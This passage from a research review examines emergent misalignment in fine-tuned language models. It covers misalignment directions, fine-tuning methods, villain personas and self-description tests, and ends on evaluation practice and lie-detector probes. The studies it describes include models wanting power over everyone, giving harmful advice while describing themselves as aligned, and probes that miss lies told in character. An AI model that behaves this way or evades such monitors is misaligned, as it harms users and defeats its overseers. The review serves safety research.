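| Remove during training | 14B, bad advice (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove during training | 32B, insecure code (Drake and Eberstadt) | 4.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
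| Remove after training | 32B, bad medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |
| Add to a model without harmful training | 14B (Nadaf) | 0.0% | 45.4% | None |
| Steer away during training | 7B, bad medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

Random directions never reproduced the main effect, so these directions have a specific role in misalignment. Nadaf extracted his directions before any harmful training, which shows that fine-tuning did not have to create them. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. Misaligned answers rose to an average of 2.8% across three repetitions, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect was small, but the misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions.

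Removing a direction after training was less effective than removing it throughout training. Removal after training cut misaligned answers by 54% in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model and by 36% in Nadaf's. The fine-tuned models may have had other ways to produce the behaviour, or removing a direction at that stage may be a weaker intervention. Nadaf's data are consistent with both explanations.

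The two papers also differ in whether the narrow behaviour survived. Nadaf's model no longer learned to give bad advice, but Drake and Eberstadt's still learned to write insecure code, at a rate of 8.0% compared with 10.4% when they removed a random direction. The most likely reason is that reckless advice is an example of the recklessness that Nadaf's directions represent, whereas a programmer can write insecure code without being reckless generally. Drake and Eberstadt also removed only one direction at each layer, and they ran the experiment once. Their result is clearer evidence than Nadaf's that a model can learn a narrow behaviour without the direction that accompanies broad misalignment.

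In the last row of the table, steering a model away from misalignment while it trained on bad medical advice doubled its rate of misaligned answers, which seems to contradict the other rows. Nadaf cites a rise from 24% to 51% in a single run. Drake and Eberstadt report three runs, which averaged 24.2% without steering and 49.7% with it. The 51% comes from one of those runs, so the two papers agree, and the effect is better established than Nadaf's description suggests.

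Drake and Eberstadt think that training compensates for the steering, and a simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the model fits the harmful answers best when its activations lie a distance *m* along the direction. Let *s* be the distance that the trained parameters produce by themselves, and let researchers add α during training. The model fits its data when *s* + α = *m*, so it learns

*s* = *m* − α.

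When the researchers stop steering, the model stays at *m* − α. If *m* were 10, for example, steering away from the trait by 4 (α = −4) would leave the model at 14, and steering towards it by 4 would leave the model at 6. Chen and others use the second method, adding the trait's vector during training, to prevent a model from acquiring the trait. If researchers instead remove the direction altogether, the activations stay at zero along it whatever the parameters do, so the training data creates no pressure to change *s*.

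The calculation has the same form as Wichers and colleagues' formula for inoculation prompting, in which a prompt that brings out a trait during training leaves the model less of that trait to learn. The calculation doesn't depend on personas. It also weakens one of Drake and Eberstadt's inferences. They steered a model towards the direction while training it on insecure code, found no broad misalignment afterwards, and concluded that movement along the direction isn't enough to install the behaviour. But if training compensates for steering, we would expect the same result even if such movement were enough.

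Misalignment from different kinds of training may not lie along one direction. Drake and Eberstadt extracted directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They rescaled the activations so that directions in which all text varies a lot would not dominate the comparison. The cosine between the code and medical directions was then 0.27, and the other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. By comparison, repeated training on code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Removing the code direction from the medical model also did not reduce its misalignment.

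Nadaf, by contrast, reports a similarity of 0.90 between models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. He measured how fine-tuning shifted each model's activations overall, without the same rescaling, which can change the result greatly. In Drake and Eberstadt's data, rescaling lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The models probably share something, but the evidence for a single villainous persona or disposition to harm is weaker than the 0.90 figure suggests.

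### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt also found that the training method can determine whether misalignment spreads. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code either with LoRA, which learns a small, low-rank correction, or by adjusting all the parameters. The last column gives the cosine between the resulting change in activations and the misalignment direction, so a negative value means the activations moved away from that direction.

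| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All parameters | 0.3% | −0.10 |

They argue that a low-rank correction is too limited to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so the model relies on a direction it already has. When training can change all the parameters, the model can learn the narrow task directly. This qualifies the earlier argument that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one, because which is easier seems to depend on how much of the model can change.

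To test for a shortcut, the researchers measured how the training error changes as activations move along the direction. Before training, moving towards misalignment lowered the error on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full-parameter training, the slope was almost zero, so moving that way no longer reduced the error. But the slope for secure code before training was −0.37. Most of the apparent shortcut is therefore also available to a model learning harmless code, and only the difference between the two pre-training slopes can reflect anything malicious about the insecure examples.

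Nadaf's measurements of the first training step warrant similar caution. A step on insecure code shifted his model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational explanation, but a step on ordinary harmless conversation shifted it more than either. After full training, the models given the educational version produced misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those given the insecure version. The original experiment found the reverse in GPT-4o.

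The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't hold for every dataset and model. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the parameters on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned. Smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low ranks on insecure code. GPT-4o did become misaligned after training on insecure code, which Drake and Eberstadt understand to have been full fine-tuning. They suggest that insecure code is "closer" to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure that distance in GPT-4o. Under full fine-tuning, secure code caused almost as much movement away from the direction as insecure code did, so that movement has little to do with malice.

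Within Qwen2.5-32B, they estimated this closeness by how strongly the direction still affected the training error in the finished model. Ranking the four kinds of training by this estimate gave the same order as ranking them by their rates of misalignment: code (0.1%), sports advice (6.4%), financial advice (13.9%) and medical advice (21.7%). Four items would fall into the right order by chance once in 24 tries, so this is only suggestive. The simpler hypothesis that more openly harmful examples cause more misalignment did worse, because the sports advice was the most openly harmful but caused less misalignment than the medical or financial advice.

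These results fit poorly with a literal version of persona selection, in which fine-tuning only updates the probability of each character. The same 6,000 examples provide the same evidence about who is speaking whether a developer trains a few parameters or all of them, so the method shouldn't matter so much. Defenders can reply that some methods carry out the update more faithfully than others, but they would then need to explain why the less faithful method produces the villainous character. The trait-level view also leaves the difference unexplained, since it doesn't predict when training will strengthen a general disposition and when the model will learn only the task. Nief and colleagues' finding that a preference for an animal passed through numbers only under LoRA is another reason not to assume that results from one method apply to the other.

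Drake and Eberstadt's measurements are evidence against the view that emergent misalignment is a return to the pre-trained state. All four of their fine-tuned chat models moved strongly back towards that state, with cosines of about 0.75 to 0.80, regardless of the fine-tuning method or whether the code was secure. Only the model trained on insecure code with LoRA also moved towards the misalignment direction, and only that model became broadly misaligned.

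### Villains in the pre-training text

If fine-tuning strengthens features for misaligned characters, the model must have learned those features from its earlier training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that data in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that features related only to the subject would cancel out.

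Most of the features that differed had no obvious connection with alignment. Among those that did, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become stronger, and features for refusal, empathy and being an assistant had become weaker. The researchers then steered the original, well-behaved version of each of the four models with about 30 candidate features, a fifth of which caused misalignment. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, raised misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The strongest in Qwen raised them to only 16%. Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never had an effect.

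The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B made it misaligned in different ways. One produced declarations by a megalomaniac who wants the world to worship him, another rigid views about how men and women should behave, and the third calls for mass mobilisation. This variety is easier to explain with several characters or ideologies than with different amounts of one disposition to harm.

However, a feature that makes a model misbehave when used for steering is not necessarily the reason a fine-tuned model misbehaves. How much a feature grew during fine-tuning did not predict how well it caused misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably suppress it in fine-tuned models.

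Strengthening the features that had weakened substantially reduced misalignment. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. This fits the persona-mediated view, because restoring the Assistant persona also restored its good behaviour. In Gemma 2, though, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment from 27.5% to 1.3%. Politeness may be part of the Assistant's character, but it may also make harmful statements less likely whichever persona the model adopts.

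Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind misalignment. The makers of the four models haven't published their pre-training data, so the pages came from an open collection that probably resembles it. The top results included fan-site descriptions of villains, stories of domination and submission, and first-person accounts of abuse. Features related to sarcasm responded to mocking writing on almost any topic. These pages activate the features, but the model may have learned them from other text.

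If such pages contain the misaligned personas, training on them might elicit those personas. The researchers selected pages for three features and wrote a matching user request for each page, so that the page became the Assistant's reply. Training on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers then had a language model write new requests and replies based on the same pages. Training on these pairs raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent. Similar pairs based on random pages reached 4.0%, so the villainous content contributed, but only when a language model had rewritten it.

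One explanation is that reciting a page about a villain is weak evidence of a model's own character, because a helpful assistant would also supply the page on request, much as it would write a story about a saboteur. *Story Imprinting* also found that the Assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that effective examples connect an existing persona to the Assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. But many of the models trained on web pages stopped answering questions coherently, so they could have become malicious without it showing in their answers.

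They leave open whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their format or because a language model wrote them, and say they know of no case where human-written examples caused emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry experiment looks like such a case, since even upvoted forum answers written by people caused some emergent misalignment. Those answers were real replies to real questions, unlike a blog post paired with an invented request. This suggests that the format matters more than who wrote the text, though the subjects and models also differed.

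### How fine-tuning moves the roles

Most of these studies examine the Assistant alone. A small, preliminary project recorded open models' average activations in 48 to 200 prompted roles, before and after harmful fine-tuning. The activations for every role moved in roughly the same direction, and a single shared shift accounted for most of the movement. Steering against that shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama.

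The trait-level view predicts a shared shift, since the same change would affect the nurse, the pirate and the Assistant. But a comparison model that stayed aligned after fine-tuning also showed one. So some of the shift must come from fine-tuning in general, and the measurements don't show how much of the rest is a change in any persona's character.

The Assistant often moved further than the other roles, and within each model family, the fine-tuned models where it moved further relative to the others tended to give more misaligned answers. This fits the persona-mediated view better, because misalignment seems to depend on what happens to the Assistant specifically. However, the Assistant also gave all the answers in the training data, and the one-layer calculation discussed earlier predicts a larger change in the context that most resembles training, even in a network without characters.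 Each family included only three to five fine-tuned models, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful statistical test.

The project also measured how often the models gave misaligned answers in each role. The average rate across roles did not reliably rise with the rate in the default persona, though it should have if a single disposition controlled all the characters. This counts only slightly against the trait-level view, because the role-play instructions could themselves have changed the models' behaviour and hidden the connection. The result does show why measuring a shared shift in activations can't replace testing behaviour, since a model may still behave differently across roles whose activations shift together.

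## Whether traits arrive together as a coherent character

Researchers can help separate the two views by measuring enough of the Assistant's traits at once. If traits spread through a persona, training one trait should also bring out other traits of the same character, as in the Scrooge example. The model's description of itself should also match its behaviour.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning changes a single disposition, a readiness to harm, and that each behaviour that depends on it becomes more common as it strengthens. Two models that are equally harmful on one set of questions would then be equally ready to harm, so they should also match on every other behaviour that depends on this disposition. Behaviour that doesn't depend on it shouldn't change. Different harmful datasets could therefore produce stronger or weaker versions of the same pattern, but not different patterns.

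### How misaligned models describe themselves

Weckauff and colleagues compared conduct with self-description in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned six copies, one on insecure code and the others on bad advice about finance, extreme sports, medicine, security and law. They then gave each copy several tests:

- For conduct, the copy answered 350 questions about discrimination, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, ten times each. A judge model scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as harmful.
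- For identification, the copy read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system in each of 150 trials, and chose the one it resembled more.
- For recognition, it saw one of its own answers next to an answer of the opposite kind, written by the original Qwen, and chose the one it would be more likely to give.
- For self-assessment, it placed itself on a scale from aligned (0) to misaligned (1), in four question formats.

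The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful, and how often each copy chose the misaligned description. The first three rows show the range across those three Qwen copies. The last column is from a repetition with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | Harmful at least once in ten tries (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Llama) |
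|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues say that the first three datasets produce a "coherent" persona and the last three an "inverted" one. The Qwen copies split the same way on the recognition test. The financial, sports and medical copies picked their own answer 88% to 99% of the time when it was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code copy picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its very harmful ones only 14% of the time.

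The security copy gave harmful answers to more questions than the financial copy did, yet it never described itself as misaligned. A single disposition therefore can't explain this table if it determines both harmful answers and self-description. If self-description doesn't depend on the disposition, the disposition can account for the security copy, but something else has to explain why the financial copy's self-description changed.

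The persona selection model easily explains the financial copy. When someone asks a malicious Assistant whether it is malicious, the model writes what such a character would say, which requires no access to its own internal states. The security copy is harder to explain. It could be playing a deceitful character, especially since the insecure-code data shows an Assistant who hides flaws from the user, but a careful liar would not give openly harmful answers to ordinary questions. The three copies that identified as aligned also rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41 on the self-assessment scale, compared with 0.04 for the original model, which looks more like a partial admission than a lie. Researchers could test for deceit by having the model describe the Assistant as a narrator, since a deceitful Assistant would have no reason to lie in the narrator's voice.

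For insecure code, the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. If every answer had the same independent chance *p* of being harmful, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in ten would be

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

This equals 65% when *p* is only about 10%. The true average is probably higher, because some questions invite harmful answers more than others. Still, if a copy usually answers harmlessly, its claim to be aligned is not far wrong, and its claim that it is more likely to give a harmless answer than a harmful one is correct. This doesn't explain the security and legal copies, which were about as harmful as the three that identified as misaligned.

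The match between conduct and self-description in those three is also weaker evidence for a character than it seems, because the descriptions themselves contain harmful opinions. One, for example, describes a misaligned system that considers gender equality unnecessary. A model with a general preference for harmful text might choose that description without having any view of itself. Descriptions that mention only consequences, such as users losing money after following the system's advice, would make a better test.

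Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful conduct without much affecting the traits behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis of activations, they found that the direction for harmful conduct was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment. But this was true of all six copies, including the three whose conduct matched their self-description, so it doesn't explain the mismatch in the other three. The two directions also came from different tasks, which could make them differ even if a single character produced both the conduct and the self-description.

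A further experiment shows more directly that self-description can change without a similar change in behavior. Weckauff and colleagues trained some copies on 600 examples in which the Assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad advice. These copies rated themselves as more misaligned than copies trained only on the bad advice, but behaved almost the same.

### Persona-model collapse

The persona-mediated and trait-level views both assume that a fine-tuned model can still keep its characters apart. Persona-model collapse, the damage to role-playing mentioned earlier, is a third possible explanation of broad spread. A trait taught to the Assistant could appear in other characters because the model no longer separates them properly, even if training has neither selected a villainous character nor strengthened a general disposition. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning degrades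 the representations that distinguish characters, and they allow that this can happen alongside a shift towards darker characters.

Their main evidence comes from the role-played moral questionnaires described earlier, which the personas answer with ratings from 0 to 5. Let *μ* be one persona's average rating of one item, and *σ* the standard deviation of its repeated ratings. Costa and Vicente define

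moral robustness *R* = 1 / (the average of *σ* over all personas and items)

and

moral susceptibility *S* = the average, over items, of the standard deviation of *μ* across personas.

*R* is the measure of consistency reported earlier. *S* is high when different personas give different ratings. Suppose a tour guide and a retired sergeant rate the importance of teaching children to respect authority, with invented averages of 2 and 3. The standard deviation of these averages is 0.5. If the guide's average falls to 0 after fine-tuning and the sergeant's rises to 5, the standard deviation rises to 2.5.

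Training on insecure code raised *S* by 70% on average across four large models, with increases between 37% and 112%. The ratings moved towards the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, 0 and 5 together made up 19% of ratings before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. *R* fell after both kinds of training. When a persona's repeated ratings of an item varied, they usually differed by a single point after training on secure code, while differences of two points or more were much more common after training on insecure code.

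A rise in *S* is an odd sign of collapse, because *S* should fall if a model can no longer tell the guide from the sergeant and their ratings become more alike. The rise suggests that the characters became cruder, not that they merged. Neither measure shows whether the sergeant still values authority more than the guide does. Researchers could check by correlating each persona's average ratings before and after fine-tuning. A high correlation would mean that the characters had survived as caricatures, and a low one would mean that the model had confused them.

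Costa and Vicente also looked for collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They recorded its state at the end of 1,000 persona prompts and calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the states along one independent direction. If the states vary equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if they vary along only one, it is 1. Moving every persona towards villainy by the same amount wouldn't change the ratio, so a fall can't come from such a shift alone. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than the one after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the two kinds of training differed by only half a point, and Costa and Vicente trained only one model of each kind. Because the model chooses its next token from the final layer, the loss there might reflect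 a narrower choice of opening words, not a narrower range of characters.

The effects were smaller with other harmful data. Bad medical, financial and sports advice raised *S* by 4% to 16% in two Qwen models and lowered *R* by 38% to 47%. Good medical advice also lowered *R*, by 26%. Costa and Vicente used gentler training settings for these datasets, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable with those for insecure code.

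The averages also depend on which models the comparison includes. In an earlier version of the paper, Costa and Vicente reported a 55% rise in *S* and a 65% fall in *R* for a group that included DeepSeek-V3.1. They later excluded this model because, after training on either secure or insecure code, it answered most ordinary questions with code. Its robustness fell by about 35% in both cases, so it lacked the extra instability that the other models showed after insecure code.

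Instability alone doesn't make a model harmful. Training on secure code caused most of the loss of robustness, yet the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models trained on it scored 93.6 and 95.7 out of 100 for alignment, at least as high as the original models. Collapse therefore better explains how a harmful trait could spread between characters than why the Assistant becomes harmful.

Another of their comparisons bears on whether the Assistant becomes a villain. Costa and Vicente had the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answer the questionnaire as eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a cult lieutenant, and these characters rated care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly, and they rated loyalty, authority and purity higher than before that training. This agrees with the results of Weckauff and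 colleagues, whose model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers but identified as aligned.

Costa and Vicente interpret the uniformly high ratings as a sign that the Assistant persona has collapsed and no longer distinguishes between kinds of moral concern. A tendency to choose high numbers could produce the same pattern. They checked that GPT-4o could still follow the answer format after fine-tuning, and it looked up the right number in a table in all 300 trials. But a lookup task has only one right answer, so it can't show whether the model favors high ratings on matters of opinion. Giving the questionnaire to models trained on risky financial advice would be more informative. If those models play an openly malicious Assistant, as their self-descriptions suggest, their ratings for care and fairness should fall.

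### Malicious answers and incorrect advice

The training examples may determine how clear a character the model learns. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* compares the effects of training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on two kinds of data. One was answers to everyday questions that GPT-5 wrote as "an evil assistant", and the other was the incorrect advice that Wang and colleagues had used. The evil answers led to much higher scores for misalignment and evil than the incorrect advice, which left both near zero. The incorrect advice lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test, while the evil answers hardly affected it.

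The researchers conclude that a shift in character drives emergent misalignment more than the spread of errors does. The comparison supports this only weakly. The evil answers openly show the trait that the judge scores, so we would expect high scores under either view. Training on false statements could also lower a knowledge score without affecting character. The near-zero misalignment after training on incorrect advice differs from what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, perhaps because these models are much smaller.

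The paper's three characters also have only one trait each, with no profession, history or tastes. The comparison shows that models learn a trait better from vivid examples of it than from mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a model that learns one trait also takes on the rest of a character.

### Ethical outlooks after safety training

Ethical theories offer a richer test because each one is a set of beliefs that should appear together. In the safety training described earlier, Del Pinal and colleagues started with a version of Mistral 7B that gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests in a safety test. They wrote sets of consequentialist, deontological (duty-based) and virtue principles, the last about excellence of character. They also wrote a subordinate set, which draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and describes an agent that leaves all its goals to humans.

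A larger model then criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests until they fitted one set of principles. Each narrowly trained copy of Mistral learned from 500 of these answers, either all about harassment or all about illegal acts, and 500 ordinary helpful answers.

Safe behaviour spread well beyond the training subject. Even the worst of the eight copies gave harmful answers to only 35.8% of the test requests. For the copies trained on illegal acts, Del Pinal and colleagues removed every example that also involved misinformation, yet the rate of harmful answers to requests for misinformation still fell from 90.7% to between 13.3% and 28.9%. This benign counterpart to emergent misalignment is just as ambiguous, because either a good character or a general readiness to refuse would lead a model to refuse such requests.

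To look for distinct characters, Del Pinal and colleagues asked each copy whether it would make each of 360 statements about ethics. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each outlook. In each pair, the first figure is for the copy trained on harassment and the second for the copy trained on illegal acts.

| Outlook in the questionnaire | Before safety training | Consequentialist copies | Deontological copies | Virtue copies | Subordinate copies |
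|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 61 | 84 / 75 | 35 / 60 | 47 / 69 | 60 / 72 |
| Deontology | 63 | 32 / 56 | 96 / 94 | 65 / 60 | 79 / 73 |
| Virtue ethics | 93 | 76 / 86 | 89 / 96 | 95 / 91 | 89 / 94 |
| Deference to authority | 57 | 38 / 45 | 53 / 55 | 47 / 53 | 68 / 63 |

Each copy's score is the change in its agreement with its own outlook minus the average change for the other three outlooks. For the deontological copy trained on harassment, agreement with deontology rose by 33 points and agreement with the other outlooks fell by 11 points on average, so it scored 44. The other deontological copy scored 31, and the two consequentialist copies scored 45 and 23. The virtue copies scored 9 and −3, partly because the model already agreed with almost everything in virtue ethics. The subordinate copies scored 8 and −1. They became more deferential but also agreed more with deontology.

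Del Pinal and colleagues argue that a generic "good assistant" can't explain these differences, and they are right about the consequentialist and deontological copies. However, the beliefs don't always form a coherent set. Someone who puts duty before consequences should reject utilitarianism, but the deontological copy trained on illegal acts gained deontological beliefs without losing utilitarian ones. After training, it agreed with 94% of the deontological items and 60% of the utilitarian ones, and the utilitarian figure was about the same as before.

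The agreement is hardly a new trait either, because the training answers state their ethical reasons. When a user asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the deontological answer explains that an act is right because it conforms to moral norms, whatever its outcome. The idea in the test items is almost the same. A stricter test would cover topics that the training answers never raise, such as whether people should give far more money to distant strangers, as a consequentialist persona might think.

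### A love of owls

Traits can also arrive together without suiting each other. In a small proof-of-concept experiment, a researcher deliberately linked a love of owls to emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The method has four steps:

1. Train a LoRA correction on risky financial advice, so that the model becomes misaligned whenever the correction is attached.
2. Freeze the correction and train the model's own parameters. With the correction attached, the model learns to answer ordinary prompts as an owl-lover. With it detached, the model learns to answer them normally.
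3. Discard the correction. The model now behaves normally.
4. Train a fresh correction on harmful advice, and ask the model for its favourite animal.

After new training on the financial data, the model named the owl 91.7% of the time on average. After training on two other harmful datasets, which were not used to create the link, it named the owl 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, with more variation between runs.

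Bad advice has nothing to do with owls, and pre-training text presumably contains no familiar type of villain who adores them, so training created this link. The model must have linked owls to some internal state that several kinds of harmful training produce. That state could be a misaligned character, but it could equally be a direction for harm, or a change that almost any fine-tuning causes. Training a fresh correction on good medical advice would test the last possibility, because the preference for owls should not appear if the link is specific to misalignment.

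An earlier version of the experiment, in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, linked owls to writing in capital letters. Steering the model towards capitals, showing it examples in capitals, or starting its reply in capitals all produced the owl trait. A system prompt asking for capitals mostly didn't, even though the model's text could look the same. The link depended more on the model's internal state than on its visible behaviour. The researcher suspects that the system prompt failed because it leaves the default Assistant persona in place.

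The owl experiment weakens any inference that traits which appear together belong to a single character. A villain's traits may return together because the model represents a villain, or because pre-training linked the traits one by one, as this experiment linked owls to bad advice. The Center on Long-Term Risk loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities, and the two explanations differ only if a persona is more than that.

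The researcher also used a similar method to weaken existing links. In each of five rounds, they trained a new correction on bad medical advice, then trained the model's own parameters to answer prompts on other subjects as the original model would, whether or not the correction was attached. Afterwards, fresh training on medical advice made 11% of answers to general questions misaligned, compared with 26% before the five rounds. The rounds had used no financial or sports advice, but training on those subjects also made fewer general answers misaligned than before, 26% instead of 50.9% for financial advice and 8.9% instead of 21.5% for sports advice. After financial or sports training, about 90% of answers on the subject of the training were still misaligned.

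The model could still learn harmful financial advice almost as before, but with about half as much misalignment elsewhere. The researcher takes this as a sign that the Assistant persona has become more robust. A weaker link between harmful advice on one subject and harmful advice on others would explain the figures just as well. The identification test could help decide between these explanations. If the Assistant persona has become more robust, a model that still gives harmful financial advice should not choose the misaligned description, whereas the Qwen model trained by Weckauff and colleagues almost always chose it.

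## What the answer changes in testing, monitoring and training

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on bad medical advice, and an evaluator then asks the model what it would do as ruler of the world. The model replies that it wants power over everyone and would never give it up. Nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned power. The company could retrain the model, restrict its use or collect more evidence, and the right choice depends on why the model gave this answer.

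### What the wish for power shows

The reply means something different under the persona-mediated view, the trait-level view and the damage explanation (persona-model collapse), in which fine-tuning has broken the model's ability to keep its characters apart.

| | Persona-mediated view | Trait-level view | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reply shows | The Assistant has become more like a character who wants power | A readiness to harm has grown, and on this question a harmful answer is about power | A villain's line has turned up in the Assistant's turn |
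| The model plays a florist | Mostly ordinary answers, apart from leakage | Harmful answers rise about as much as for the Assistant | The florist answers much like any other role, and changes opinions between tries |
| The model describes itself | As misaligned | No firm prediction | Differently from one try to the next |
| The evaluator challenges the reply | The model stands by it | No firm prediction | The model often drops it |

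The reply alone is weak evidence for any of these. It may be a fluke, and merely wishing for more power would not count as misaligned under the stricter criteria of Wang and colleagues.

The evaluator should first ask the model many such questions while it plays a few ordinary roles, such as a florist and a tour guide, and then ask the same questions of a copy trained in the same way on good medical advice. This test requires little more than one extra training run, and it shows how much of the later testing the evaluator has to repeat for each role. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the Assistant's answers are misaligned. If the florist's rate is 2%, the trait is mostly bound to the Assistant. If it is 18%, the cause could be a general disposition or strong leakage from the Assistant, but in either case changing the role won't make the model safe. If the copy trained on good advice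 also reaches 15%, the bad advice is probably not the main cause.

Harmful advice can damage a model more than good advice can, so a low rate in the comparison copy doesn't rule out damage. The evaluator should also check that the florist still knows about flowers. The good and bad advice should be equally long, because *An Emergent Mirage* reports that both misalignment and recovery from it are highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The paper also reports that an internal sign of misalignment described in earlier work, an abrupt change in the LoRA correction during training, did not consistently match the model's behaviour, so such a sign can't replace the test.

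The "Are you sure?" challenge described earlier is a good second step. In *when role playing do models believe what they say*, a Llama model fine-tuned to play historical figures defended their outdated beliefs 14% of the time and reasoned from them in 35% of follow-up questions. For an emergently misaligned version, tested on a different set of false claims, the figures were 56% and 82%. Damage alone doesn't easily explain such consistent reasoning from false claims, but both of the other views can.

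### When the default persona is a good guide

Testing the Assistant is enough if traits spread independently of personas, except for roles that themselves encourage or discourage the trait, but it covers only one character if traits are bound to personas. The evidence lies between these extremes, so finding a bad trait in the Assistant is better evidence that other personas have it than not finding it is evidence that they don't. In the goblin experiments, a habit the model learned as the default Assistant spread to other prompts, but a habit it learned under another prompt would barely have shown up in a test of the Assistant.

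A model that seems aligned on standard questions can still be misaligned when the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations was also misaligned when the prompt resembled code.

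The cue here was a format, so asking the model the same questions while it played a florist would probably have missed the problem. An evaluator needs to know which system prompts, formats, subjects and other contexts the model was trained in, and to test it in each. Results for the default persona can stand for the others if the training had no distinctive contexts and a few very different personas show about the same change from the original model. If the evaluator doesn't know the training history, a clean result for the default persona is evidence about that persona only.

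A rare persona can still matter in a widely used product. If 2.5% of conversations use a persona, as with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, and 20% of those conversations include harmful answers (an invented figure), then one conversation in 200 includes harmful answers even if the Assistant is perfectly safe.

### Detectors built on one persona

A company may also monitor the model's activations while people use it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A probe trained on the Assistant's lies might learn a pattern that appears only when the Assistant lies. If deceit is persona-bound, the model may produce it in another way when it plays a pirate, and the probe will miss it.

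A probe can also fail because of what it learned from its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception on the 8,916 answers they kept. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default Assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the character's system prompt.

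One reason was that probes confused truth with following instructions. Let *t* be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let *c* be 1 for an answer that follows the instructions and −1 for one that doesn't. Suppose that the probe's score is

*at* + *bc*,

where *a* and *b* are positive. If every true answer in the training data follows the instructions and every false one breaks them, then *c* = *t*, and the score (*a* + *b*)*t* separates them perfectly. When the system prompt asks for a flat-earther, the false answer is the one that follows it. Now *c* = −*t* and the score is (*a* − *b*)*t*, so if *b* is larger than *a*, the probe rates falsehoods as truer than facts. Its perfect score on the training data gave no warning of this.

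von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for this confusion and for two others, in which a probe tracks how likely an answer is or what the current character believes. Every earlier probe failed at least one. They then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including cases where the true answer breaks an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false best across the characters. They designed both the probe and the tests, so it needs an independent trial. Still, its success suggests that some representation of truth is shared across personas, and that better training data can fix part of the problem even if other traits are persona-bound.

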